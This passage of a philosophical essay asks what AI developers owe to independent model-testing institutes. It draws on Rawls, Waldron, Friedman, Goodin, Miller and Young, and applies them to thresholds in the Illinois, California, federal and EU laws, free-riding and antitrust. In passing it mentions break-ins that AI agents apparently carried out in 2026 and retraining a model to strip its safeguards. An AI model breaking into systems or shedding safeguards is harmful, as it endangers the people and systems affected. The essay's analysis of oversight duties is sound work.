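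It isn't obvious that a testing institute is the kind of institution Rawls meant. He was mainly thinking of constitutions, courts and economic systems. The philosopher A. John Simmons raised the problem with an imaginary Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which some people in Montana set up to circulate philosophers' papers and find them jobs. The institute treats its members fairly, and it writes to Simmons asking for his dues. Simmons thinks he owes nothing, because people can't impose an obligation on him merely by founding an institution, however just it is.

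Waldron replies that an institution can be just in the sense that it operates fairly, or in the sense that it does something justice requires. The philosophers' institute is just only in the first sense, since helping philosophers is nice but nobody is entitled to it. Waldron then imagines an institute that helps the homeless. Suppose homeless people are entitled to more than the state gives them, and this is the only organisation dealing effectively with the problem. Waldron thinks we might then have to pay whatever the institute decides is our share. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but wonders whether the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

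By this test, an institute that looks for catastrophic dangers is like the institute for the homeless, assuming that people are entitled to some protection from grave risks that others impose on them. So are tests of hiring software, because job applicants are entitled to fair treatment. A leaderboard that shows which chatbot people most enjoy talking to is more like the philosophers' institute.

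### Why support one institution and not another

A duty to support just institutions seems to be owed to all of them equally. In Waldron's example, if New Zealand and France both have just laws, the duty appears to bind a New Zealander to French institutions as much as to New Zealand's. But most people think they have a special relationship to their own country. The same problem would arise for a developer in California, which would seem to owe support to every competent testing body in the world.

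Waldron answers by distinguishing insiders from outsiders. New Zealand's tax and welfare systems exist to decide what is fair among people in New Zealand. Those people are insiders, so they must accept the systems' decisions and carry the burdens they assign. A person in France is an outsider and only has to avoid undermining the systems. Waldron borrows from Kant to explain why a system of justice may be limited in this way. People who live side by side have the most frequent and dangerous conflicts, and they can't wait for the whole world to agree before settling them.

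Waldron's main example of an outsider's duty is the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents blew up in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing one person. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. It was wrong to obstruct the case as well as to bomb the ship. But the officials had never promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had probably never benefited from them. Waldron concludes that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions.

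*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* objects that Waldron confuses the natural duty with the duty not to harm, and that his distinction between insiders and outsiders depends on a theory of fairness. The first objection is right about the *Rainbow Warrior*. Interfering with a trial damages a court, but the case doesn't show that anybody has to pay for one. Waldron has a separate argument for active support, though. He thinks people must pursue justice and can't do it well without institutions to coordinate their efforts and settle their disagreements. If so, they have to help create and maintain those institutions.

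In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) complains that accounts like this one ignore the need to give something back for benefits received. That is a good reason to keep the duty of fair play as well, but it doesn't show that there is no natural duty, since a developer could owe support on both grounds.

Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders gives fairly sensible results for testing bodies. The British AI Security Institute exists partly to examine leading models, so a developer whose model is popular in Britain is an insider even if its headquarters are in San Francisco. A bakery in Leeds is also an insider because the institute protects its staff and customers, and the bakery contributes through its taxes. A bakery in Peru is an outsider, so it must not hack into the institute but owes it no money.

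Waldron says that when several institutions compete to do the same job, the one that gets support must be just and effective, and there must also be a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals. Often it is reason enough that the institution is already dominant or that most people prefer it. He thinks a territory needs a single system partly because rival systems may fight each other, and partly because some rules, such as driving on the left, work only if everyone follows them.

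These reasons don't apply very well to testing. METR and the British institute can test the same model without coming into conflict, and the second test may catch something the first one missed. So a developer can fulfil the natural duty by supporting any of several good evaluators. The weakness of this imperfect duty is that it leaves a developer free to pick the most lenient one. Technical standards are closer to the driving example, since two incompatible standards can be worse than either alone.

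### Whether companies have these duties

Rawls and Waldron were writing about people. The economist Milton Friedman thought that a business's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) wrote that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they want, which usually means making as much money as possible while following the law and "ethical custom". He argued that an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is spending other people's money. It comes from the owners if profits fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages fall.

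Friedman compared this to a tax. The executive decides who pays, how much, and what the money is for, without the elections, courts and legislatures that restrain a government. Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since being good at selling a product doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation. To those who said social problems were too urgent to wait for politics, he answered that they had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get their way by undemocratic means.

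Friedman's doctrine allows some spending on social purposes. The managers of a hospital or school can put its purpose ahead of profit, because that is what its founders wanted. A sole owner can give away whatever he likes. A company may also spend money on a good cause if this helps its business, although Friedman disliked calling this social responsibility. So he would not object to a developer that pays for testing because customers like it or the law requires it. A developer that is a public benefit corporation, the form Apollo Research adopted in 2026, falls somewhere between an ordinary company and Friedman's hospital, because its investors knew it had a public purpose.

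The comparison with a tax works only if the money belongs to the owners. An executive who pays the company's debts isn't taxing the shareholders. If a developer owes precautions to the people it endangers, paying for those precautions is more like settling a debt than giving to charity. Friedman would have disagreed, since one of his examples of improper spending was reducing pollution by more than the law and the company's interests required. But he also told companies to follow ethical custom, and taking care not to injure your neighbours is one of the oldest customs. He doesn't explain why it wouldn't cover pollution.

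His doubts about competence also carry less weight here, because a developer knows a lot about what its own models can do, even if it knows nothing about inflation. It's also hard to say that supporters of testing have failed to persuade the public. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development. Public support doesn't create a legal requirement, though, or settle who should pay for the tests.

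Friedman's argument is a stronger objection to the natural duty. If everybody has that duty, shareholders have it too, and they can fulfil it by paying taxes or giving their own money to an evaluator. It is hard to see why the company must then fulfil it again on their behalf.

In 2009, the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argued that the duty not to do harm gives multinational companies a responsibility to promote just institutions in countries that lack them. Roughly, a mining company can't count on avoiding harm in a country with no working courts or safety inspectors, because nobody will stop its mistakes or compensate the victims. If it wants to stay there, it has to help the country develop those institutions. Hsieh points out that the duty not to harm applies to managers as individuals, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a company is itself a moral agent.

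AI developers are in a similar position wherever nobody can check their models. But some writers who share Hsieh's conclusion think a duty not to harm is too weak to support it, because a company could avoid harm by being very careful or by leaving the country, without building any institutions. They argue instead that large companies have acquired political power, and that positive duties come with it.

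In a later address, Hsieh agreed that multinationals should do more to support institutions that protect human rights, but warned against making companies responsible for protecting people's rights against third parties. That is normally a job for states, which claim an authority that companies don't have and shouldn't take over.

One reading of Rawls also allows companies to leave justice to others, through a division of labour in which a society's main institutions look after justice so that people and businesses can get on with their own affairs. Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, thinks this doesn't excuse companies completely. Citizens still have to support just institutions, mostly through actions such as voting and paying taxes, and companies might have a similar duty, especially where the institutions are weak or incomplete. The philosopher Abraham Singer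 goes further, arguing that companies should sometimes step in when the state has failed to secure justice, because they have the power to do so.

Smith would prefer companies to strengthen legitimate states rather than replace them. He also suggests limiting a company's responsibilities to the goods it deals in. A drug company, for example, would have some responsibility for how disease research is done. By that standard, an AI developer should help with the testing of AI but need not repair the school system. This version of the duty is more believable than one that makes every rich company responsible for every missing institution. But it still depends on a disputed view of what companies are for, whereas the argument from risk depends only on the ordinary idea that people should pay for the precautions their own activities require.

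### Whether companies that pay will also be in control

If A, B and C are persuaded by this and open the institute, they will presumably write its charter, appoint its first director and choose which dangers it looks for. The public will have gained an institute, but three companies will have made decisions that governments normally make.

Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, make a general objection to arrangements like this. They criticise Palazzo and Scherer's model of corporate responsibility, which gives companies a part in making public policy. In their view, it lets companies hold others accountable, when the problem was supposed to be how to hold companies accountable. They would take any policymaking role away from companies and leave it to political NGOs and other groups that properly represent citizens.

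Hsieh discusses a case that shows how difficult this can be. In 2012 General Electric pledged $18 million to a nonprofit that trained American teachers to use the Common Core, a set of standards for what schoolchildren should learn. Forty-six states had adopted the standards, so in one sense the company was helping to carry out a choice that governments had already made. But the Common Core was controversial, and the money supported only one side. A state that relied on the training might also have found it harder to reverse its decision.

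The best reply is that a developer can have a duty to fund an institution without having a right to steer it. No premise in the argument from risk gives the developer a say in how the institute works. Similarly, a company that pays a tenth of a town's taxes doesn't get a tenth of the seats on the council. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate funding from control in this way for AI testing. Companies would pay and could give technical advice, but would not choose their evaluator or vote on which evaluators get the work.

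This answers the objection in principle, but a company doesn't need formal rights to have influence. If A provides half of the institute's money and can stop whenever it likes, the staff will hesitate to publish something A would hate. A compulsory payment largely solves this problem, because A can't withdraw it. It would also satisfy Friedman, who said that anyone who wants to raise money for social purposes should set up political machinery to do it.

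New institutions are harder, because somebody has to write the rules before any payment is compulsory. Moriarty and Hussain's objection is therefore most serious for the part of Rawls's duty that concerns creating new institutions. Developers could provide the initial money and let people outside the industry write the charter and choose the director. They could also ask a legislature to make them and their rivals pay. Elected officials would then decide what the institute is for, although they would have to examine the developers' suggestions carefully, since a company that asks for a law usually wants to influence its wording.

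## Which developers the duties fall on

If everyone has a duty to help set up a missing testing institute, each developer can reasonably ask why it should go first. Somebody in particular has to write the institute's charter and pay its first month's rent, and sharing the duty doesn't settle who. The duty not to damage an institution is easier, because every company can obey it at once without consulting the others.

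Philosophers call a duty imperfect if it leaves some choice about how to fulfill it. Repaying a loan is a perfect duty, since the borrower owes a specific sum to a specific lender by a set date. A developer with an imperfect duty to support independent testing may choose which evaluator to help. But if it turned down every evaluator for ten years, it would have violated the duty, even if no single refusal was wrong.

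The AI industry can't take on the duty for its members either. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, notes growing agreement among philosophers that states can have duties of their own, because they have clear membership rules and ways of making decisions that are distinct from their members'. Companies have these too, but the industry as a whole doesn't. Nobody will carry out a duty that falls on the whole industry until it becomes duties for particular companies.

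### Goodin's lifeguard

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) asks why governments put their own citizens first. He argues that special duties are only "distributed general duties", a way of dividing among particular agents the work that everyone has a duty to see done.

Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. They all have a duty to help, but if they all dive in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the rescue is her job. She probably got the post because she swims well, but on Goodin's view her responsibility comes from the appointment, not her swimming ability. If she turns out to be bad at the job, the remedy is to appoint someone else.

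Goodin adds that if the bathers want to swim without having to watch out for one another, they have a duty to make sure there is a lifeguard. Similarly, developers can get on with their own products and leave an institute to check dangerous models, provided one exists and can do the job.

People who assign a responsibility should also supply the means to meet it. Goodin makes this point about poor states, but it also applies to the American testing centre, which is supposed to examine some of the most capable models on a small budget. If the assigned party fails, the responsibility goes back to everyone. Goodin compares this to a hospital that admits a patient and, through a clerical error, leaves him off every doctor's list. Responsibility for him then falls on all the staff doctors rather than on any particular one.

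### How a company gets singled out

Appointment is only one way to decide who has a duty. The most familiar way, used in the argument from risk, is to ask who caused the problem. This can work even if nobody was to blame. Anthropic and Irregular both unknowingly helped cause the break-ins of 2026, and that is reason enough to look to them for repairs before looking to Baidu. But it doesn't work for problems that nobody caused, such as the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

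Looking for whoever can help most easily in those cases confuses how effective someone's help would be with how much it would burden them, as the political philosopher David Miller pointed out in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). The strongest swimmer on the beach, for example, may hate doing rescues. A frontier developer's engineers could write excellent tests, but their time is expensive and outsiders would distrust the results. Giving money and spare computing time would burden the developer less and raise fewer doubts, though still some.

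The duty to support shared institutions must depend on more than ability, because a large oil company could fund METR more easily than most AI developers could. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams also finds capacity alone too simple a test of who is responsible, and asks in what order companies and other agents should step in when a state fails to act.

Sometimes only one party can help, as in Goodin's example of a person who is alone on the beach when somebody starts to drown. The developer of a closed model is in a similar position. Outsiders can chat with the public version, but only the developer can let them test the model without its safeguards, read its training records or see it before release. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluations need data, logs and model access, and that frontier companies hold most of these.

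Being the only one who can provide something doesn't by itself create a duty to provide it. On Goodin's account, there must first be a general duty. People are entitled to a check on models that could endanger them, so the developer of such a model has to open it to testers. A company whose small model reads invoices is also the only one that can open that model, but it has no duty to do so because nobody is entitled to see inside it.

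A developer can also take on duties by accepting a role. If it agrees to lead a standards committee, it has to do the work, even if another company would have been a better choice. But governments and evaluators hold most of the important roles in testing, so few of a developer's duties arise this way.

Other duties come from promises. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators. A rival that made no such promise may owe evaluators access for other reasons, but it wouldn't break its word by refusing. A company can therefore avoid duties of this kind by not making any promises, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on promises.

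Promises are hard to explain on Goodin's view, which treats special duties as a convenient division of labour. He rejects the competing view that a contract creates a duty from scratch, as when he signs a lease and then has to let a particular man live in a room of his house. But suppose Anthropic promised METR access, then cancelled it and gave it to an equally good evaluator. The public would be as safe as before, but METR could still complain that Anthropic had broken its promise. At least some special duties therefore seem to be more than a convenient division of labour.

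Finally, a legislature can turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one by fixing in statute who must do what and by when. But, as Goodin recognises, assigning a job to some people may let others off too easily. Bathers may stand and watch while the lifeguard botches a rescue. Likewise, a developer just below a legal threshold may conclude that testing is not its responsibility.

### When the answers conflict

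Miller wrote about what he called remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He concluded that causing the harm, being to blame for it, being able to help and belonging to the same community as the victims can each connect somebody to the problem, but that none of these decides every case. When several people have connections, we have to judge whose are strongest. In his later book, as Dzah summarises it, Miller also counts benefit and "outcome responsibility", roughly, responsibility for what one's choices produce, with or without blame.

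Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that this might excuse states from putting right suffering that they caused and were to blame for. Among the three imaginary developers, A is the largest and C is the reckless one. If the institute needs money now, A's ability to pay might outweigh C's recklessness. The objection is fair if C never has to pay. But A could pay now because people are in danger, and the institute could bill C for its share over the following years. Brooks adds that no international mechanism makes states accept their responsibilities. It is easier to make companies within one country pay, because a legislature can require it.

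The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), which is largely about clothes made in sweatshops, that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, including shoppers who have broken no rule. She suggested four things to consider in working out what each person should do: their power over the system, the privilege they enjoy because of it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

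By these tests, A should do far more than C, since A has more power and gains more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a collective ability that other developers lack. Young's third consideration, interest in change, is the strangest, because the people with the greatest interest are often the victims. A job applicant rejected by faulty software would share responsibility for getting such software tested. Young didn't mean that victims are to blame or should pay. The applicant could complain or join a campaign, and might know things about the fault that nobody else does.

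The theories differ on C's responsibility. On Miller's, C's recklessness is a strong reason to hold it responsible. On Young's, C is a minor figure, and on Goodin's, the job would go to whoever could do it best, which might be a government. Miller's approach is the most convincing for dividing the cost of tests, because it takes into account who made them necessary. Young's is more useful for starting an institution that nobody in particular prevented.

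### Five kinds of company

The duties fall most clearly on frontier developers, because they create the risk, can afford the tests, control access to their models and have usually made some commitments.

A startup that sells a legal-advice chatbot built on another company's model can't show anyone how the model works inside. But it wrote the chatbot's instructions, chose the documents it can search and knows who its customers are, and only the startup can share these things with testers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about a model in one setting should not transfer automatically to another. If so, the model's developer can't provide everything testers need, and the startup owes them access to its own product when a mistake could seriously hurt someone. The startup also needs information from the model's developer. If it retrains the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests,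 the startup creates a new risk, and its small size doesn't excuse it.

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so evaluators can test it without asking permission, and academics can study it on public computers. This contributes to shared institutions and could count towards the developer's imperfect duty. But the developer can't take the weights back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A test after release can warn people about a dangerous model but can't stop it from spreading. The duty to give outsiders access is therefore most urgent before release, when only the developer can grant it. Tests at that stage should cover what the model does with its safeguards removed.

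The theories disagree most about a company that only makes chips. Young would expect a good deal from it, because it profits from the growth of AI and has some power over who gets to build it. Goodin would give it no special duty until somebody assigned it a task that it could do well. Miller's theory would connect it to the problem through its wealth and, in the later version, its profits. Its causal connection is weak, since the same chips are also used for other purposes, such as weather forecasting. If profit and wealth were enough, electricity companies that supply data centres would have to help pay for virology tests, and hardly anyone believes that. The chip maker has a better reason to help public computing facilities, because they lack the chips it makes, though this is still an imperfect duty.

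The last case is a developer in a country that doesn't take part in the institution. If a Chinese company offers its model in Britain, the British institute has the same reason to examine it as it has to examine an American one. If the company stays out of Britain, Goodin would expect Chinese institutions to assign it its responsibilities. But an epidemic wouldn't stop at the border, so the company also owes precautions to people abroad. It can fulfil that duty by paying for a competent test at home. If nobody there can do one, the model is like a patient who has no assigned doctor, and institutes in other countries share a responsibility for examining it as far as they can.

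### Where the law draws the line

Legislators mostly single out companies by size, measured by how much computation they use in training and how much money they take in or spend. The usual American threshold for training computation is 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, almost four months to do that many.

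| Law | Training computation | Company size | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | over 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million revenue in a year | publish a safety framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million revenue in a year | the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), "large" | over 10²⁶ | over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | a safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
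| FRONTIER Act (proposed), "very large" | over 10²⁶ | over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | the same, plus ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months |
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ | none | test the model and reduce serious risks |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places some duties on smaller frontier developers too. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe they occurred, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also pay a "pro rata share" of the state's costs of running the scheme, although the Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. The first fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million, or 0.2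 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reports every six months only from "very large" developers, though Kalkar and colleagues describe this as a duty of large ones. If the bill passed, it would also override the Illinois audit requirement, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But as of September 17, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

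In the EU, by contrast, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold if it seems comparable. This lets officials correct misclassifications, but leaves developers with some uncertainty about whether their models will be covered.

The startup mostly falls outside these laws. According to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois law isn't aimed at the tools most businesses build or customise. But its definition of a "frontier model" counts the computation used in the original training as well as in any later retraining, so a startup that lightly retrained a huge model could arguably have made one. It would still be exempt from the audit unless its revenue was above $500 million.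 The European Commission's guidelines avoid most of this problem by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

Illinois law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so releasing weights doesn't exempt a developer. The federal bill goes slightly further and names the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A chip maker has no duties under either text unless it trains a large enough model itself. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. Fines would be harder to collect from a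 company with no property in the United States.

### Whether size is a good stand-in

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the federal bill as a "risk-based system" with requirements that vary with the size of the developer. Size isn't the same as risk, but it is much easier to measure. A company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, and an accountant can check its revenue.

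Computation is a reasonable guide to risk for general-purpose models trained at about the same time, because larger ones can usually do more. It becomes less reliable as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A dangerous ability that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in three years, and the next company to train a model with it could stay below the threshold. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk. The threshold also leaves out specialised models. A model trained only on the genes of viruses might be dangerous, but the Illinois definition doesn't cover it because it isn't designed for general use.

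The federal bill requires the official in charge to set the thresholds so that they include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But it allows the official only to raise them. Raising the thresholds makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to cross them, but it doesn't help if small models become dangerous. Both could happen at once, and then no single number would be right.

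Revenue is a poor measure of risk. A company that has raised $5 billion, trained a very capable model and sold nothing yet would owe no audit in Illinois. Revenue is a somewhat better measure of benefit and ability to pay. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue would pay 0.4 per cent of it. A company just inside the federal bill's "large" class might have yearly revenue of only $17 million, so the audit would take about 12 per cent. But that company spends at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add only 0.6 per cent to that, so spending is the better measure of what it can afford. An earlier draft of the federal bill used $500 million in revenue as its only test, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so adding a spending test was an improvement. The company that sells nothing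 would still be exempt, because the bill covers only companies that meet both tests.

The laws mistakenly use one threshold to decide both whether a model should be tested and whether its developer can pay for the testing. The need for testing depends on what the model could do, just as a restaurant needs a hygiene inspection even if it is losing money. If a company trains a dangerous model and can't pay to test it, the company should be lent the money, or a public institute should do the testing.

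### Which duties are general and which are special

All five companies have a general duty not to damage shared institutions. They also have a duty to support just ones, but this duty is imperfect, so what it requires differs greatly between them. The startup may do enough by paying its taxes and answering an evaluator's questions honestly. The duty requires much more of a frontier developer, which could easily afford to fund a good institute.

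Giving testers access is a special duty of whoever controls the thing that needs testing. A developer can't buy its way out of it, since doubling a donation to METR doesn't let METR see the model. Paying for tests is also a special duty, and it should follow the risk a company creates, not its size. Duties of fair play bind the companies that take the benefits, and promises bind those that made them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* uses the term for duties owed to particular people. A promise to METR is special in that sense too, while the duty to pay for safety tests may be owed to the whole public.)

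The duty to step in when an institution fails is harder to assign because it falls on everyone collectively. Goodin thinks one of our more important duties in such cases is to organise political action so that the whole community does its part, instead of trying to do everything alone. A frontier developer that sees the American centre failing doesn't have to build a replacement by itself, but it should press Congress to fund a better one, as OpenAI has done, and keep its models available to other competent evaluators in the meantime.

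## What a developer owes when its rivals do not contribute

Until a legislature makes every large developer pay for testing, a developer that is willing to contribute has to decide what to do about rivals that aren't. The imaginary institute from earlier costs $60 million a year and is worth $50 million to A, $20 million to B and $10 million to C. If C refuses to pay its $7.5 million share, A and B can still cover the whole bill, with A paying $42.9 million instead of $37.5 million and B paying $17.1 million instead of $15 million. A still gains $7.1 million and B gains $2.9 million, while C gets its $10 million benefit without paying.

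In this case A and B have a selfish reason to pay, so it hardly matters whether they also have a duty. But if the institute cost 72, all three would gain by sharing the cost, while A and B would lose 2 between them if they paid it alone. The public's 200 would then depend on whether A and B owe more because C does not contribute.

### Doing more than a fair share

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to sacrifice more to help others than they would if everyone did their part. He saw helping others as a shared project, so when one person shirks, it is unfair to hand the work to those who have already done theirs. On this view, A and B owe only 45 and 18 towards the 72, which leaves the institute 9 short, though they may pay the rest if they like.

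The standard objection to Murphy's principle is a rescue case. Two adults pass a pond in which two children are drowning, and each adult could easily save one. One of them walks off. Murphy's principle implies that the other has done enough after saving one child, which hardly anyone can believe. Murphy discussed such cases and recognised that his principle fits them badly.

Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that people have a duty to take up the slack when others don't do their share. The adult who stays has a complaint against the one who left, but the second child has treated nobody unfairly and shouldn't drown because of a dispute between rescuers. David Miller is closer to Murphy. He thinks people who have done their share have met the demands of justice, and that those still in need have their claim against the shirkers.

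Karnein's side seems right about the institute, at least at first. The people it protects didn't cause C's refusal, and 2 is a small loss for two large companies when 200 is at stake. But the institute needs money every year, unlike a rescue that is over in minutes. If A and B always cover the gap, C will never have a reason to pay. A and B could cover it while the danger is pressing, announce what C owes, and ask a legislature to collect it.

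The answer also depends on why A owes anything. If A owes money because its own models are dangerous, C's refusal doesn't change what A owes, and A doesn't have to pay for C's risk. When the 60 is divided by risk, the missing 27 is the money for checking C's models. Checking them is a job for a government, or for everyone under the natural duty of justice, and Murphy's limit is more plausible there.

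### Taking steps towards a group that can act

Before developers can divide the cost of shared institutions, someone has to bring them together. The philosopher Stephanie Collins considered this stage in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013). The AI industry is like a crowd of strangers, which can't itself have a duty to carry out a rescue that needs several people. But each stranger can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could do it. Each should also respond to what the others do. If someone shouts for help with a boat, for example, another stranger should take the other end, because launching a second boat would be useless.

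The first steps take A little effort. It can draft a budget, invite B and C to discuss it and say how much it would pay. C's silence doesn't excuse A from trying, but if nobody answers after several serious attempts, A has probably done what this duty requires. The duty has an obvious weakness, which is that a company could hold meetings for years and claim to be fulfilling it. Collins's condition that the steps lead towards a group able to act helps a little, because meetings that never produce a budget or a way of voting aren't leading to such a group.

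The Frontier Model Forum already has a board, staff and a way of collecting money, so the frontier developers that belong to it can't claim they have no way to act together. They could use the Forum, or set up another body if an industry group is the wrong owner for a testing institute.

### When each would pay if sure of the others

Developers willing to pay can still fail to open an institute. Suppose C definitely won't contribute, the cost is again 60, and A and B must each pay its share before knowing whether the other will. If only one pays, the institute never opens and the money is lost.

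| | B pays 17.1 | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays 42.9** | A gains 7.1, B gains 2.9 | A loses 42.9, B gets 0 |
| **A does not pay** | A gets 0, B loses 17.1 | both get 0 |

Neither company can free ride here, since the institute needs them both. Each does best by paying if the other pays, and by keeping its money if the other doesn't. Economists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will pay with probability p, paying is worthwhile for A only if

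50p > 42.9

which means p has to be above about 0.86. The threshold for B is the same, because 17.1 is the same fraction of 20. With C on board, each company would need only a 75 per cent chance that both of the others would pay. C's refusal therefore raises the bill and also makes A and B need more confidence in each other.

Conditional pledges are the simplest remedy. Developer A promises 42.9 on condition that total pledges reach 60, and otherwise pays nothing. A pledge then carries almost no risk, so even a developer with a low opinion of its rivals can make one. The Paris climate agreement had a similar condition, taking effect only after at least 55 countries with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined. The economist Alex Tabarrok has proposed paying a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed, which gives people a reason to pledge even when they expect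 failure. A foundation could fund the bonus for far less than the cost of an institute.

Pledges do not get C to contribute, because A and B can reach 60 without it. A and B could make their own contributions conditional on C's, but if C still refused, they would together lose 10 a year by carrying out the threat, and C might well not believe they would do it.

Publishing who has paid what helps with both problems. A and B can see whether the other is keeping its word, and C's customers, investors and job applicants can see that it isn't contributing. This puts pressure on C only if those people care. A law is more reliable, since it removes the doubt and makes C pay its 7.5. The duty to organise therefore includes asking for such a law, especially for companies that already have lobbyists.

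### The cost of being the one that pays

C can spend what it saves on building better models, but this is a weak reason for a developer to object to paying a fee. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. The institute's whole budget is 0.2 per cent of that. A small developer has a better case, but its fair share would be much smaller.

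Delay is more serious. If testing takes a month and only A waits for it, C may release first and keep the customers. A can also argue that the public would be worse off if it fell behind, because it is the more careful company. This argument can be correct, but any developer can make it, including a reckless one. A developer that relies on it should at least be able to show that the delay would lose it the lead and that its rival is less careful. An outside evaluation would be good evidence on how careful the rival is.

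Some companies have put a version of this objection into their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several developers measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken everyone's standards. Suppose C drops a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks. A then drops its own because attackers can go to C anyway, and B follows because both rivals have done so. Each step adds little risk compared with the one before, but all three developers end up without the safeguard.

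A's reasoning has some merit, since withholding help that is freely available elsewhere protects few people. But this is true only if the same help is equally easy to get elsewhere. The reasoning also doesn't cover break-ins by the models themselves, since any break-ins by A's agents would add to those by C's.

If A, B and C all waited a month, none would lose its place. But they would have to agree to wait, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

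### What competition law allows

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety arguments fit awkwardly into this test. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

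The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed antitrust specialists how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. The Justice Department can already write a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One specialist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Another suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns within existing law.

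On September 18, 2026, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. These remarks show that both men favoured a slowdown, but they don't show that their companies had agreed on one.

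AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) treats the request as a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that suits the leading companies could also protect them from competitors that are catching up, and a broad exemption would cover agreements that have little to do with safety.

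Antitrust law gives a developer little excuse for refusing to fund an institute, because companies that share the cost of testing and publish the results for anyone to use can still set their own prices and release dates. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Developers would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to punish a rival that does not contribute, for example by persuading cloud companies not to serve it, because courts can treat that as an illegal boycott.

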